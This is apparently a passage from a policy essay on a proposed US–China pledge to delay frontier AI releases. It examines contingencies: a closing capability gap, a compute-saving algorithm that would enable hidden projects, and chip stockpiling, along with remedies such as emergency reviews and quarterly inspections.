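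China would be making a real promise, since its developers would have to wait as soon as they took the lead. It would still have to be patient, because a 6-month American lead that shrank by 0.8 months a year would last more than seven years. If China wanted to catch up sooner, it could ask for a longer American wait, as long as the wait stayed shorter than the lead.

### If the gap closes

The revised pledge depends on the United States having a comfortable lead. Suppose the true lead is only 4 months and ending distillation doesn't slow China at all. The American waiting period would then reduce the lead to 2 months after the first year and to nothing after the second. Washington would probably withdraw before then, and it might do so sooner than necessary because the margin of error in comparing models can be about 2 months.

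A Chinese developer that is 2 months behind could also catch up while American companies wait 60 days. If a review finds that the American lead is below 3 months, the pledge should therefore require every developer to go back to waiting whenever it beats its own previous best. By then Chinese models would be nearly as useful in research as American ones, so equal waits should cause roughly equal delays.

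Beijing could correctly object that the rule changes just as China is about to win. Both governments would have to accept this when they signed. They would be agreeing in advance to gradually reach something close to the enforced tie in Plan A. A government determined to come first won't stay in the pledge once winning looks possible, regardless of the clause.

### If a new algorithm needs much less compute

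The pledge covers named laboratories because few organizations have enough chips to build a frontier model. If someone found a method that cut the compute required by a factor of ten, a hidden project that had needed 30,000 chips and 97 days to match a run of 10²⁶ operations could get the same result in the same time with 3,000 chips. Those chips would draw about 3.4 megawatts, so they could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Smaller companies outside the pledge could also build models that previously only the named laboratories could build.

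In the discussion that followed Plan A's announcement, one reader argued that restrictions on data centres would fail for this reason. The reader wanted the United States and China to restrict the publication of AI research, require security clearances for researchers, and station officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient method, and either could run it in secret. The AI Futures Project also worries that such restrictions on research would make it harder for the public to judge safety claims.

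The critics are right that the risk is serious, but secrecy doesn't solve it for a pledge between the two governments. Sharing the method shows both countries what to look for, but also lets both cheat. If only one country knows the method, the other can't use it to cheat, but its understanding of what to inspect is out of date. A developer that found such a method would also have little reason to report it if that meant tighter limits.

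An emergency review is the most practical safeguard. Evaluators who see a large drop in the compute needed for a known result would notify both governments without describing the method. The governments would then have 14 days to agree to lower the inspection threshold or cover more laboratories. If a thousand organizations could use the method, no list of laboratories could cover them all, and the pledge should end rather than give both governments false confidence.

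### If one side stockpiles chips

Neither version of the pledge stops a country from buying chips. At 2026 rates, the United States would add about 18 million H100-equivalents in a year, bringing its total from 15 million to 33 million. Huawei's production would bring China's total from 2 million to 2.9 million, and the rented chips would raise it to 3.9 million. Even if the United States kept every promise, its total would grow from 7.5 times China's to about 8.5 times, or to more than 11 times without the rented chips.

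The danger is that those chips become available for training when the pledge ends. China could prepare for that day by directing state companies to buy chips to serve customers and then hand them to a national laboratory.

A clause could require each country to use any chips it adds after the baseline only to serve customers, and to move them into research gradually over the six months after the pledge ends. That would work if the pledge expired and both governments wanted to avoid a sudden race, but it wouldn't bind a country that had left in order to start one. Plan A addresses this by putting the new chips within the rival's reach, which gives a country more to lose by leaving but also makes a crisis more dangerous.

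The quarterly reviews could at least reveal the stockpile while it was still small. If the United States had added 4 million chips by the first review, Beijing could ask for more rented compute or a limit on further purchases before it agreed to the second stage. Washington could do the same if Chinese state companies suddenly bought far more chips than their customers needed.
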